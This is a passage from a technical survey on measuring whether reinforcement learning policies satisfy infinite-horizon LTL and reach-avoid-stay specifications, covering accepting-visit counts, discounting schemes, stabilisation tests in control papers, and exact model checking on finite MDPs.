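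The pattern reverses when SpecRLBench tests two robots together in Zone. GenZ-LTL averages 6,339 visits on response tasks and 29 on persistence tasks. One of these response tasks requires each robot to keep travelling between two zones so, as before, thousands of visits would mean thousands of trips. The simplest explanation is that the two row labels were swapped.

### Other reports from 2026

Later papers still use this measure. Cloete and colleagues report mean accepting visits over 512 runs for each of ten training seeds, with 95% confidence intervals, and state that each run lasts up to 2,000 steps. These details make the counts easier to interpret. But the intervals cover only the uncertainty in the mean count, so narrowing them would not make the count a better estimate of the probability of satisfying the specification.

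*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) calls it standard to report the number of visits to accepting states for infinite tasks. It compares DeepLTL with SemLTL, a method that builds only the parts of the automaton it needs during a run. On Zone tasks that require the robot to reach several places in order and then stay in one, DeepLTL averaged 914 visits and SemLTL 2,503. On patrol tasks that combine many alternative routes with a safety constraint, DeepLTL averaged 2.13 and SemLTL 2.44. Neither pair of averages shows what share of the runs would have kept visiting accepting states forever.

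In another group of Zone tasks, DeepLTL produced no action within 600 seconds, while SemLTL averaged 3.73 visits. Here the count shows that SemLTL can make progress on formulas that DeepLTL cannot process in time.

### How the mean can rank policies wrongly

Two hypothetical patrol robots each run for 1,000 steps in a test. The fast robot completes a round every 10 steps, but in each round it has a 0.2% chance of getting stuck forever before it finishes. The slow robot takes 50 steps per round and never gets stuck.

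The fast robot's expected count is 0.998 + 0.998² + … + 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90.5, and the slow robot's is 20. Yet the fast robot eventually gets stuck with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability is 0, while the slow robot's is 1. Over an infinite run, the fast robot completes 0.998/0.002 = 499 rounds on average. The slow robot needs almost 25,000 steps to overtake it, so the counts from a shorter test put the robots in the wrong order.

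An average also does not show how the visits are spread over the runs. A policy that completes 20 rounds in every run has the same mean as one that completes 40 rounds in half of its runs and none in the rest. If both patterns continue indefinitely, the first policy satisfies the specification with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5.

The published standard deviations measure variation between training seeds, not between runs of one policy, so they don't show such a split. They can show that the seeds differ, as they did for LTL2Action in FlatWorld. On the Zone persistence tasks, GCRL-LTL has a mean of 2,048 visits and a standard deviation of 2,619. Four policies with about 740 visits and one with about 7,280 would produce those figures.

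Leaving out the runs with violations causes a different error: it can give a worse policy the higher count. Suppose half of the test layouts are easy and half are hard. Policy A completes 40 rounds on each easy layout and 10 on each hard one, for a mean of 25. Policy B also completes 40 rounds on each easy layout, but it enters a forbidden zone on every hard one. SpecRLBench's rule excludes those runs, so policy B gets a mean of 40.

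Guo and colleagues call the count a secondary measure of efficiency and report the violation rate next to it, so readers can see the problem. It affects their results on the Arm recurrence tasks, where GCRL-LTL averaged 9.60 visits and DeepLTL 8.40, but GCRL-LTL violated safety in 25% of its runs and DeepLTL in 6%. If violating runs counted as zero visits, DeepLTL would lead with a mean of about 7.9 to GCRL-LTL's 7.2.

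Publishing each run's count and the step of its last accepting visit would reveal most of these cases. In the fast robot's test, about 18% of runs would have no visits after the robot got stuck. These data wouldn't prove anything about infinite runs, but they would distinguish slow policies from stuck ones.

### One formula, several counts

The count also depends on the automaton, which is not part of the specification. One automaton for GF blue can enter its accepting state every time blue holds, while another can enter it only every second time. Both accept exactly the traces on which blue holds infinitely often, but the second automaton halves the count.

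Even with one construction, a visit means different things for different formulas:

| Formula | A usual accepting state | What one visit records |
|---|---|---|
| GF blue | blue has just held | one step in blue |
| GF blue ∧ GF green | a round is complete | one visit to each zone |
| FG green | green has held since the jump | one step in green after the jump |
| G ¬red | red has not held yet | one safe step |
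| F blue | blue has held | one step since the robot reached blue |

This is why SpecRLBench's persistence counts in Zone are in the thousands and its recurrence counts are not. Abate and colleagues build automata that track an inner goal such as "eventually blue", send an acceptance signal when the robot achieves it, and then reset the goal. A robot that parks in blue for 50 steps therefore produces 50 signals for GF blue. For GF blue ∧ GF green, it would have to drive back and forth to keep producing them. Formulas with large counts have the most influence on a mean over several formulas.

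For persistence, the count also depends on when the policy jumps. If a robot enters green at step 100 of a 1,000-step run and remains there, the same trace yields about 900 visits to accepting states if the policy jumps at step 100, about 100 if it jumps at step 900, and none if it never jumps.

### The discounted return as a weighted count

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and accepting visits are the natural choice. Let rₜ be 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state at step t and 0 otherwise. The discounted return of a run is

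r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. This is again a count of accepting visits, but a visit at step t is worth only γᵗ. A test count gives every step before the limit a weight of 1 and every later step a weight of 0. Discounting replaces the sudden cutoff with a gradual one.

Discounting can put much of the weight on early steps. Jackermeier and Abate use discount factors of γ = 0.94 in LetterWorld, 0.98 in FlatWorld and 0.998 in ZoneEnv, which place half of the total weight on roughly the first 11, 34 and 346 steps, respectively.

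Their appendix adapts an example by Cameron Voloshin, Abhinav Verma and Yisong Yue that shows how discounting can favour the wrong policy. A larger version makes the effect clearer. At the start, the policy chooses one of two actions:

- Action a leads with certainty to a loop that visits an accepting state at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on.
- Action b leads with probability 0.99 to a loop that visits an accepting state at every step from step 1. With probability 0.01, it leads to a trap that has no accepting state.

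The satisfaction probabilities are 1 and 0.99, so a is the better choice. With γ = 0.99, the expected returns are

a: γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰) ≈ 9.5

b: 0.99 × γ / (1 − γ) ≈ 98.0

Maximising the return therefore selects b. Increasing γ does not fix this, because the ratio of b's return to a's approaches 9.9 as γ approaches 1. In Jackermeier and Abate's version, a visits an accepting state at every second step, and b has the higher return for every γ above about 0.01.

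The loss in satisfaction probability is only one percentage point here, but it can be total. Suppose b instead has a 1% chance of entering the trap at every step. Its return is then 0.9801/0.0199 ≈ 49, still five times a's, but its satisfaction probability is 0.

Jackermeier and Abate accept this bias because they want policies that finish tasks quickly. They state that the policy with the highest discounted return may not have the highest satisfaction probability. Abate and colleagues also note the bias. The counts in these papers therefore come from policies rewarded for speed in both training and testing.

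### Eventual discounting

In 2023, Voloshin, Verma and Yue proposed a remedy called eventual discounting, which discounts visits to accepting states but not the steps between them. In the form Jackermeier and Abate give, the first visit is worth γ, the second γ², and so on, regardless of when the visits happen.

Any run with infinitely many visits now has the same return, γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99. Action a has a return of 99, and action b, which has a single 1% risk at the start, has a return of 0.99 × 99 = 98.01. The better action has the higher return, and dividing both returns by 99 gives the exact satisfaction probabilities, 1 and 0.99.

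The division works perfectly here only because failed runs contain no accepting visits. In general, a run can make some visits and then fail. A failed run with n visits has a return of γ + … + γⁿ, and dividing by γ/(1 − γ) leaves 1 − γⁿ. This is never larger than n ln(1/γ), since 1 − e⁻ˣ ≤ x for every x. Let O be the expected number of accepting visits on runs that fail. The rescaled return is then at least the satisfaction probability and exceeds it by at most

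ln(1/γ) × O.

Jackermeier and Abate extend the original result from one formula to a distribution of formulas. They prove that the policy with the highest eventual return has a satisfaction probability within 2 ln(1/γ) × sup O of the best possible, where sup O is the largest value of O over all policies. The factor of 2 appears because they allow for errors in both directions.

The version of b with a 1% risk at every step makes 99 accepting visits on average before it fails. With γ = 0.99, its rescaled eventual return is about 0.50, although its satisfaction probability is 0. This is within the bound, because ln(1/0.99) × 99 ≈ 0.995. With γ = 0.9999, the rescaled return falls to about 0.01.

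Choosing a suitable γ thus requires some knowledge of O. If a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each visit, O is about a million. For γ = 0.99, the bound on the error is then about 10,000, which is too large to constrain a probability. Reducing the theorem's bound to 0.01 would require γ to be within about 5 × 10⁻⁹ of 1. The tester doesn't know the failure probability in advance, since the test is meant to estimate it.

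Eventual discounting also removes any incentive to hurry. A robot receives the same reward whether it reaches its next station in 10 steps or 10 million. Jackermeier and Abate describe how to train DeepLTL with eventual discounting but leave the experiment to future work.

### Letting the discount factor approach 1

Alper Kamil Bozkurt and colleagues had already found a related solution in 2020. Their scheme discounts by γ_B at accepting states and by γ, which is closer to 1, at all other states. It gives a reward of 1 − γ_B for each visit to an accepting state. Eventual discounting corresponds to setting γ to 1.

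For the original actions a and b, the returns are

a: γ¹⁰(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_Bγ⁹)

b: 0.99γ

With γ_B = 0.99, they change with γ as follows:

| γ | Return of a | Return of b | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.917 | 0.990 | b |
| 0.99999 | 0.991 | 0.990 | a |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.990 | a |

Bozkurt and colleagues proved that on a finite MDP, a policy's return approaches its probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often as the discount factors γ and γ_B approach 1, provided γ does so fast enough that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0. This condition is needed so that the discounting between accepting visits becomes negligible compared with the discounting at each visit. γ_B has to approach 1 so that the finitely many accepting visits of a failed run are worth less and less.

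The theorem describes a limit and doesn't specify which values are close enough for a given task. In the table, even γ = 0.9999 leads to the wrong action. If a's loop took 1,000 steps instead of 10, γ = 0.99999 would fail too. As with O, the values needed depend on features of the environment that are unknown during learning.

### Average reward

Maximising the long-run average reward per step also avoids discounting, but it does not work here either if the reward is 1 for each accepting visit. Action a would average 0.1 per step and b would average 0.99, because the average measures how often accepting visits happen rather than whether they continue forever.

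A reward with memory can correct this. Suppose the policy earns 1 at each step if it has visited an accepting state within the last ten steps. After the first few steps, a always earns 1, while b earns 1 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. The long-run averages are 1 and 0.99, which again match the satisfaction probabilities. This rule works only because the designer knows that ten steps are enough. In a random environment, the gap between visits may have no upper limit.

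In 2024, Xuan-Bach Le and colleagues showed that a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the run and sets the reward, can translate any LTL objective on a finite MDP into an average-reward objective. Under this translation, every policy that maximizes the average reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the LTL objective. They also showed that a learner can find such a policy in the limit by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems.

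Both results concern optimal policies. They don't imply that a non-optimal policy's average reward equals its satisfaction probability. Convergence in the limit also doesn't let the learner determine when its current policy is good enough to stop learning.

### Why a learned value is not a satisfaction probability

Suppose a developer trains a policy with one of these corrected objectives and well-chosen discount factors. After training, the value network, which estimates the expected return from each state, outputs 0.99 for the initial state. For several reasons, this output does not establish that the policy satisfies the specification with probability 99%.

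The theorems describe the policy that maximises the return, or the exact return of a fixed policy, and training provides neither. Jackermeier and Abate use proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that improves a neural network policy in small steps but is not guaranteed to reach the optimum. The value network is an approximation learned from sampled runs, and its error may be largest in the rare states where the policy fails, because the training data contain few such states.

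DeepLTL's value estimates also concern only finite sequences of subgoals. During training, a run ends with a reward of 1 once the policy completes its sequence, and with −1 if it enters a state it should avoid. At test time, the method forms a sequence by repeating the automaton's loop k times. Even the exact value function would therefore be only a lower bound on the discounted probability of k accepting visits, and it would not show whether the visits continue after that.

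Eventual discounting can also leave wrong value estimates uncorrected. In a trap with no accepting state, the reward is 0 and eventual discounting applies no discount, so the usual update rule, v(s) = r + γv(s′), reduces to v = v, which every number satisfies. If the network starts with a value of 0.5 for the trap, updates based on this rule leave it at 0.5. With Bozkurt and colleagues' γ = 0.99999, the only solution is the correct value of 0, but repeated updates of the trap take about 69,000 rounds to halve the error.

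Extra rewards can also shift the estimate. Cloete and colleagues guide training with a potential function Φ that is higher when the robot is closer to its next subgoal, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an infinite run, the discounted terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the same. But the initial state's value falls by Φ(s₀), so it can no longer be read as the original return.

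A tester could skip the value network and estimate the return directly from new runs of the finished policy. This works well for the ordinary discounted return. With γ = 0.998, the steps after step 10,000 carry only about two billionths of the total weight, so a run of that length determines its return almost exactly. The low weight on distant steps is also why the return can favour a policy that eventually fails.

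With eventual discounting, future visits to accepting states do not lose weight as time passes, so a finite run no longer determines the return. After n visits, the rescaled return of a run is between 1 − γⁿ and 1. For a run with 100 visits and γ = 0.99, the range is from 0.63 to 1. Raising γ to 0.9999 makes the return match the satisfaction probability more closely but widens the range for the same run to between 0.01 and 1.

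## How is reaching a set and then staying in it tested?

Control engineers usually test persistence without an automaton. They record how close the system comes to the target, how long it stays there, and where it is when the run ends. These figures are easier to interpret than counts of accepting visits, but a system can score well on any of them and still leave the target later.

### Arriving sooner and never staying

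*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) shows the difference between reaching and staying with a double integrator, which behaves like a cart on a straight track. Its state is a position p and a velocity v, and the controller chooses an acceleration between −1 and 1. The goal is p = 1, and there is nothing to avoid. A controller that minimises the time to first arrival reaches p = 1 sooner than one that stabilises the cart, but then swings back and forth through it forever, whereas the stabilising controller stays there.

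A cart that starts at rest at p = 0 and moves at full acceleration passes p = 1 after √2 ≈ 1.41 seconds, at speed 1.41. If it always accelerates toward the goal, it continues to p = 2 before it stops, comes back through p = 1 at the same speed, returns to p = 0 and starts again. Each cycle takes about 5.7 seconds. To stop at the goal, the cart must accelerate for one second and brake for one second, so it arrives after 2 seconds.

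Both controllers have a success rate of 100% on a reach-avoid test, and the oscillating controller ranks first if the test also records arrival times. If the goal were the strip from 0.9 to 1.1, the oscillating cart would spend only about 5% of its time there.

The trouble is that the goal allows any velocity, but the cart can remain at p = 1 only if v = 0. According to So and Fan, reaching and stabilising give similar results when every goal state is an equilibrium, a state in which the system can remain. Finding the equilibria of a complicated robot is hard, and the goal may not contain any.

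Chenevert and colleagues tested reach-avoid policies on two simulated vehicles: an air taxi that must avoid a building and other aircraft, and a tractor that must pull alongside a moving combine harvester and keep pace with it. The air taxi safely reached its target in 98.9% of runs but completed reach-avoid-stay, which also requires staying in the target, in none. The tractor safely reached its target in every run and completed reach-avoid-stay in 73.5%. In one tractor run, the policy began to brake in the middle of the target, which was too late to stay in it.

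Newer papers still report only how often a policy reaches the set. For example, *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 94% reach rate for its method on a simulated hopping robot with random noise in its actions.

### Four measures of convergence

So and Fan define stabilisation by the distance between the state and the target set G:

lim sup (k → ∞) of min (y ∈ G) ‖xₖ − y‖ = 0.

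The test uses the distance from the state at step k to the nearest point of the set G. The condition holds if, for every tolerance ε > 0, this distance stays below ε from some step on. Reaching G only requires the distance to be 0 at one step.

A run can get ever closer to a set without entering it. Suppose a cart is to the right of the strip from 0.65 to 0.85 and halves its distance from the edge at every step. The distance tends to 0, so the run meets So and Fan's condition. But the cart is never in the strip, so the run violates FG target. Every run that satisfies FG target also meets So and Fan's condition, because its distance is exactly 0 from some step on.

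An engineer can close this gap by aiming for a smaller set inside the target. If the cart's distance to the strip from 0.7 to 0.8 tends to 0, the cart eventually stays within 0.05 of that strip. It is then always between 0.65 and 0.85, so the run satisfies FG target for this larger strip.

A finite run cannot show what a distance tends to, so testers often measure the share of time spent inside the target after first entry, or the share of the last few steps spent inside it. The table applies both measures to four hypothetical runs, each observed for 1,000 steps.

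| What happens | Time inside after first entry | Last 50 steps inside | FG target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters at step 100, leaves at 150, returns at 200 and stays forever | 94% | 100% | True |
| Enters at step 100 and drifts out for good when the battery fails at step 5,000 | 100% | 100% | False |
| From step 100, alternates forever between 300 steps inside and 100 outside | 78% | 100% | False |
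| Gets ever closer to the edge without crossing it | No entry | 0% | False |

Ranking runs by the time after first entry puts the run with the failing battery above the one that overshoots and then settles. Checking only the last 50 steps correctly ignores the overshoot, because FG target allows any finite number of exits, but it also passes the run that leaves every 400 steps. A longer window would catch that run, but the tester doesn't know in advance how long the window has to be.

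A fourth measure is the share of initial states from which the system appears to converge. The tester samples many initial states, runs the policy from each, and applies one of the tests above. The result estimates how much of the sampled region belongs to the policy's region of attraction, the set of states from which the system converges to the target. This share depends heavily on where the initial states are sampled. For example, if no policy could succeed from half of them, even a perfect policy would score 0.5.

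### Training can converge when runs do not

A run converges when the system's state settles under a fixed policy. "Convergence" also describes training, which has converged when further updates no longer change the policy much.

The oscillating cart's controller minimises the time to first arrival, so training that converges perfectly on this objective still produces a cart that never settles. Pan and colleagues prove that their training algorithm converges with probability 1 to a stationary point of its objective, where small changes to the policy bring no improvement. Their theorem covers the sequence of policies produced during training and does not establish where a robot goes under the last one.

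A flat learning curve is also a poor sign of when to stop training. Chenevert and colleagues found that continuing to train after the loss and reward looked stable made unusual failures less likely in their tests.

### DeepLTL's time in the region

Jackermeier and Abate test persistence by counting the steps the robot stays in the target region after the automaton's jump, the move that commits the policy to staying there from then on. The table gives means over five policies with 500 runs each, with the standard deviation across policies.

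| Specification | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|
| FG blue | 265.53 ± 94.54 | 562.81 ± 136.28 |
| FG blue ∧ F(yellow ∧ F green) | 178.12 ± 62.88 | 336.81 ± 69.43 |
| FG magenta ∧ G ¬yellow | 406.52 ± 75.22 | 587.98 ± 123.63 |

DeepLTL stayed longer on all three tasks, and about twice as long on FG blue. But the score, like a count of accepting visits, depends on when the policy jumps as well as on the robot's movements.

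In continuous environments, DeepLTL learns a probability of taking the jump at each step. It blocks the jump wherever it would lead to immediate failure, so for FG blue the robot must already be in the blue region before it can jump. The robot may wait there for any number of steps before jumping, and those steps don't count in the test.

For a single run, the score is

(step at which the robot leaves, or the run ends) − (step of the jump).

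A failure can therefore score the same as an apparent success. Suppose two runs each last 1,000 steps. In one, the robot jumps at step 200 and leaves blue at step 763. In the other, it jumps at step 437 and is still in blue at the end. Both runs score 563.

The jump could support a more informative test. Once the robot has jumped, a single step outside blue means the product run has failed. The share of runs in which the robot leaves blue after jumping would therefore estimate how often the policy breaks its commitment to stay in blue within the time limit. That share would not be the share of runs that violate FG blue, because a robot that leaves can come back and stay.

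### How So and Fan's method works

So and Fan train policies to reach a goal set, stay there and avoid unsafe states on the way. They give each state a cost l(x), which is 0 in the goal and grows with distance from it, and a safety function h(x), which is positive only in unsafe states. The ideal policy minimises the total cost l(x₀) + l(x₁) + … over an infinite run while keeping h(x) ≤ 0 at every step. If the total is finite, the costs must tend to 0, so the system approaches the goal.

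A common way to handle the safety requirement is to add λ times the violation to the cost and raise λ while violations continue. As So and Fan point out, λ may then grow without limit because violations are unavoidable from some starting states. Training then becomes unstable or favors safety over reaching the goal.

Their method, EFPPO, gives the policy a cost budget z instead. During training, the policy tries to minimise

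max{ largest h(xₖ) in the run, total cost − z }.

The policy concentrates on safety when the budget is large, because the safety term is then the larger of the two, and on reaching the goal when the budget is small. Each step reduces the budget according to zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − l(xₖ).

EFPPO trains one policy for a range of budgets. It then samples many states, searches in each for the smallest budget that brings the maximum to 0 or below, and trains a second network to predict this budget. The final controller uses the predicted budget in each state.

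In training, So and Fan discount the ideal objective with γ = 0.97 to keep the total cost finite, which puts half of the weight on the first 23 steps. A discounted total can be finite even if the system never approaches the goal, so a finite cost no longer implies convergence. Whether the policy keeps the system at the goal therefore has to be tested.

### What the ten-fold gain means

So and Fan report a "stabilize rate", the share of runs that reach the goal and stay in it for the last 50 time steps, and a separate safety rate. In the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot has to bring its torso into a strip between positions 2.8 and 3.0 and stay there, hopping backwards if it starts too far ahead. In the F16 task, a simulated fighter jet has to settle at an altitude between 50 and 150 feet without leaving a narrow flight corridor.

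| Method | Hopper: safe | Hopper: stabilised | F16: safe | F16: stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety penalty | 0.000 | 0.893 | 0.000 | 0.917 |
| PPO, fixed penalty of 1 | 0.676 | 0.661 | 0.657 | 0.742 |
| CPPO, adjusts λ during training | 0.724 | 0.087 | 0.827 | 0.012 |
| EFPPO | 0.833 | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.843 |

The paper's abstract claims "ten-fold increases in stability performance" without naming the comparison. The figure is consistent with the Hopper results, where EFPPO's stabilise rate is 9.7 times CPPO's. On the F16 task, it is 70 times CPPO's. CPPO is fairly safe on both tasks but almost never stays in the goal. EFPPO's stabilise rate is only 1.3 times that of PPO with a fixed penalty on Hopper and 1.1 times on the F16 task, although EFPPO is also safer.

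The stabilise rate includes unsafe runs, so PPO with no penalty scores 0.893 on Hopper with no safe runs. So and Fan don't report the share of runs that were both safe and stabilised, but it can be bounded using the separate safety and stabilise rates. On Hopper, the share is at least 0.833 + 0.843 − 1 = 0.676 for EFPPO and at most 0.661 for PPO with a fixed penalty. On the F16 task, it is at least 0.666 for EFPPO and at most 0.657 for PPO with a fixed penalty. EFPPO therefore did better on the full task in both cases, though its lead may be as small as 0.015 on Hopper and 0.009 on F16.

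Fifty steps is a short time over which to test whether a policy stays in a set. With the step sizes in So and Fan's appendix, it is 0.4 seconds for Hopper and 2.5 seconds for the F16. Hopper's strip is 0.2 units wide, so a torso drifting through it at less than 0.5 units per second could be inside for the whole window. The paper does not state how much time the robot had to settle before the window began.

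The F16 simulator stops updating the aircraft's state when the aircraft leaves the range of angles for which the model is valid. An aircraft frozen at 100 feet would therefore appear to hold its altitude perfectly. The definition of the stabilise rate does not exclude such runs, although the safety rate counts them as violations.

So and Fan sample starting states from a rough box because they don't know from which states the Hopper and F16 tasks are possible. The box may therefore include states from which the task is impossible. The rate of 0.843 is a share of the starting states sampled from this box, and a different box would give a different rate.

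So and Fan also tested a simpler task, a double integrator with a goal strip from 0.65 to 0.85. A method called PPO-SIS was safe in every run but stabilised in only 18% of them. Its policy had equilibria outside the goal, so the cart could converge to a point outside the strip.

### First learn where staying is possible

Chenevert and colleagues divide reach-avoid-stay into two learning problems. They first find what they call the robust viability kernel, the set of states from which a controller can keep the system in the target forever. They then train a policy to reach that set instead of the target as a whole.

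Their cart test shows why the target and its viability kernel differ. The target extends from −1 to 1. The controller can accelerate the cart by up to 3 in either direction, and a disturbance can counter this by up to 2. In the worst case, the controller can slow the cart by only 1 unit per second, so a cart moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. A cart entering at −1 has 2 units of space, so it can stay in the target only if its speed is at most 2. At the centre, the limit is about 1.41. A faster cart is in the target but outside the viability kernel.

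To compute such sets, let c(x) be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and let m(x) be positive inside the target and negative outside it. Write u for the control, w for the disturbance and x′ for the next state. The value of staying is

V_stay(x) = min{ c(x), m(x), max_u min_w V_stay(x′) }.

The min takes the smallest margin at any point in the run, which the controller maximizes and the disturbance minimizes. The value is negative if the disturbance can force the system out of the target or into an unsafe state, however late this happens.

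The value of reaching uses this result:

V_reach(x) = min{ c(x), max{ V_stay(x), max_u min_w V_reach(x′) } }.

At each step, the inner max compares stopping the search here with continuing. Stopping is worthwhile only if the controller can keep the system in the target set from this state on. The outer min records the worst safety margin along the way. An ordinary reach-avoid method uses m(x) instead of V_stay(x), so it counts every target state as a success, even one the system is about to leave.

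The final controller follows the reaching policy until the system enters the viability kernel, then switches to the staying policy.

Chenevert and colleagues computed the cart's values in a table, without neural networks, and found a reach-avoid-stay set with a volume of 28.67. A baseline that builds one function to prove both safety and convergence found a set with a volume of 1.98.

Neural networks were trained for the air taxi and the tractor. The two-stage policies completed reach-avoid-stay in 93.0% of 1,000 runs for the air taxi and 99.3% for the tractor, compared with 0% and 73.5% for the reach-avoid baseline. All of these runs started in states that the policies' own networks had identified as winnable, so the rates do not measure performance from arbitrary starts.

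They also tested the identified sets with 2,000 runs of 500 steps for each vehicle, half starting inside the set and half outside. The set correctly predicted success or failure for 95.8% of the air taxi's runs and 99.4% of the tractor's. A failed run from outside the set counts as a correct prediction, but it shows only that this policy failed from there, not that every policy would. A successful run shows only that the vehicle stayed until step 500.

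### Ordinary and strict reach-avoid-stay

Ordinary reach-avoid-stay allows the system to enter the target, leave, and return for good. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, study a strict version in which the first entry has to be final. In LTL, it is

G ¬unsafe ∧ (¬target U G target).

One example is a racing car that overtakes an opponent and should not fall behind again. Every run that satisfies the strict version also satisfies the ordinary one.

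Oh and colleagues use the same two recursions but replace c(x) in the reaching step with

min{ c(x), max{ −m(x), V_stay(x) } }.

This expression is negative in unsafe states and in target states from which the system cannot remain in the target. The reaching policy therefore treats entering the target too fast as a failure, like hitting a wall.

For example, a cart might have five possible states, with c equal to 1 in all of them and m equal to 1 in the target and −1 outside it.

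| Situation | What can follow | V_stay | V_reach, ordinary | V_reach, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching fast | Approaching slowly, or in target fast | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Approaching slowly | In target, stopped | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| In target, fast | Past the target | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Past the target | In target, stopped | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| In target, stopped | In target, stopped | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the ordinary definition, a cart that approaches the target fast can either brake or overshoot and come back, and both choices have value 1. Under the strict definition, overshooting has value −1, so the cart must brake. A cart that starts in the target at high speed cannot satisfy the strict definition, although it can still satisfy the ordinary one.

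The two definitions are easy to confuse in a results table. Chenevert and colleagues define the task in the ordinary way, but when they tested their sets, they counted a run as successful only if the vehicle never left the target after entering it. A vehicle that entered the target, overshot it, and then returned to stay would satisfy their definition but fail their test.

### A robot jump and a car race

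Oh and colleagues use their values in a safety filter. A simple task policy proposes an action, and when necessary the filter replaces it with the closest action that keeps the value from falling too fast. They compared three filters with the same task policy. One considers only safety, one uses ordinary reach-avoid values, and one uses the strict reach-avoid-stay values.

In the first task, a four-legged robot has to jump across a 25 cm gap, land safely and remain safe. In simulation, a learned adversary pushes it with forces of up to 30 newtons. The second task is a simulated two-lap race without disturbances, in which a small car has to overtake as many opponents as it can. The table summarises 1,000 jumps and 1,000 races per filter.

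| Filter | Jump: crossed | Jump: success | Race: no collision | Overtakes per race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 0.8% | 0.7% | 98.2% | 1.00 |
| Reach-avoid | 87.4% | 63.3% | 56.8% | 3.59 |
| Strict reach-avoid-stay | 89.7% | 86.9% | 98.0% | 9.63 |

The reach-avoid and strict filters got the robot across the gap about equally often, but of the robots that crossed, 72% went on to succeed with the reach-avoid filter and 97% with the strict one. The safety-only filter usually left the robot on the near side, where it was safe but had not done the task.

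The tests of staying were short compared with what the specification requires. A jump counts as a success if the robot remains safe until the episode ends, but Oh and colleagues do not say how long an episode lasts. They also show a real robot making the jump but do not report its success rate. In the race, an overtake counts once the car has kept its lead for 5 seconds. The simulator then removes the overtaken opponent and places a new one ahead, so the test cannot show whether the car would have kept its lead for longer.

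### What the guarantee leaves out

Oh and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the system in states from which strict reach-avoid-stay is still possible, under any disturbance within the allowed bounds. If the system enters the set of target states where it can stay, it remains there forever. The proof covers every starting state that has a positive reaching value or is already in that set.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will reach the set. Suppose the task policy keeps the robot still on the near side of the gap, and the robot can safely stay there. Its value does not fall, so the filter does not intervene. The robot could then stand there forever without reaching the set, even though it remains able to.

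The proof also assumes exact values, but the experiments use neural networks. Oh and colleagues state that the guarantee does not automatically extend to learned values and policies. The success rates are therefore evidence of how the trained filters behave within the tested time, but they do not confirm that the theorem applies to those filters.

The discounting used in training makes staying forever especially hard to learn. Without a discount, the equation for V_stay can have many solutions, just as the update rule for a trap has many solutions under eventual discounting. The two papers obtain a single solution in different ways.

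Chenevert and colleagues multiply the next state's value by γ. States from which the system can stay in the set forever then have a value of exactly 0. If the system must leave the set after n steps and the margin outside is −1, the value is −γⁿ. The sign is correct, but with γ = 0.99 and an exit after 1,000 steps, the value is only about −0.00004. They describe a training loss of 0.001 to 0.01 as typical of a well-trained policy, so a network with that loss is unlikely to distinguish such a late exit from staying forever.

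Oh and colleagues instead train the staying value toward

(1 − γ) × current margin + γ × min{ current margin, next value }.

A state that the system can hold forever with a margin of 1 now has a value of 1, which is much easier to distinguish from 0. But if the system must leave after n steps and the margin outside is −1, the value is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive whenever n is at least 69, so even an exact solution of the training equation would misclassify those states as ones the system can hold forever. Raising γ to 0.999 moves the threshold to 693 steps.

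## How is the exact probability computed when the environment's model is known?

If the environment is a finite MDP with known transition probabilities, a computer can calculate the satisfaction probability without any test runs. The calculation covers infinite runs because almost every run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters one of a few groups of states that it can never leave. The group it enters determines whether the specification holds.

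### The algorithm

1. Combine the policy with the MDP to get a Markov chain.
2. Form the product of this chain with an automaton for the specification.
3. Find the bottom components of the product, the groups of states that all reach one another and that a run cannot leave.
4. Mark every bottom component that contains an accepting state.
5. Solve linear equations for the probability of reaching a marked component.

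In step 1, a policy that always picks the same action in a given state leaves one distribution over next states. If the policy samples its actions, the chain averages over them:

P_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives an example with four states. In the first state, the policy goes up with probability 0.3, and going up leads to the second state with probability 0.2. The chain therefore makes this move with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

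Using an automaton with jumps in step 2 gives only a lower bound on the policy's satisfaction probability. A deterministic automaton gives the exact value, but step 4 must then use that automaton's acceptance rule. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes one such type, the deterministic Rabin automaton. Its rule consists of pairs of state sets (I, J), and it accepts a run that, for at least one pair, visits I infinitely often and J only finitely often. Step 4 then marks a bottom component if, for some pair, the component contains a state from I and none from J.

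Two common formulas, GF a and FG a, don't need an automaton. A bottom component of the original chain satisfies GF a if a holds in at least one of its states, and FG a if a holds in all of them.

For step 5, let x(s) be the probability of reaching a marked component from product state s. Then

- x(s) = 1 if s is in a marked bottom component,
- x(s) = 0 if s is in an unmarked one,
- x(s) = Σ P_π(s, s′) · x(s′) for every other state, where the sum runs over the next states s′.

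Steps 3 and 4 have to come first because otherwise the equation for a trap would be x = x, which leaves its value undetermined, as under eventual discounting. Once these steps identify the trap as an unmarked bottom component, its value is fixed at 0 and the remaining equations have exactly one solution.

### Why almost every run ends in a bottom component

From every state of a finite chain, a run can reach some bottom component. If the current group of mutually reachable states isn't a bottom component, the run can move to another group, and it can't return once it has left. The chain has finitely many groups, so a run can make only finitely many such moves.

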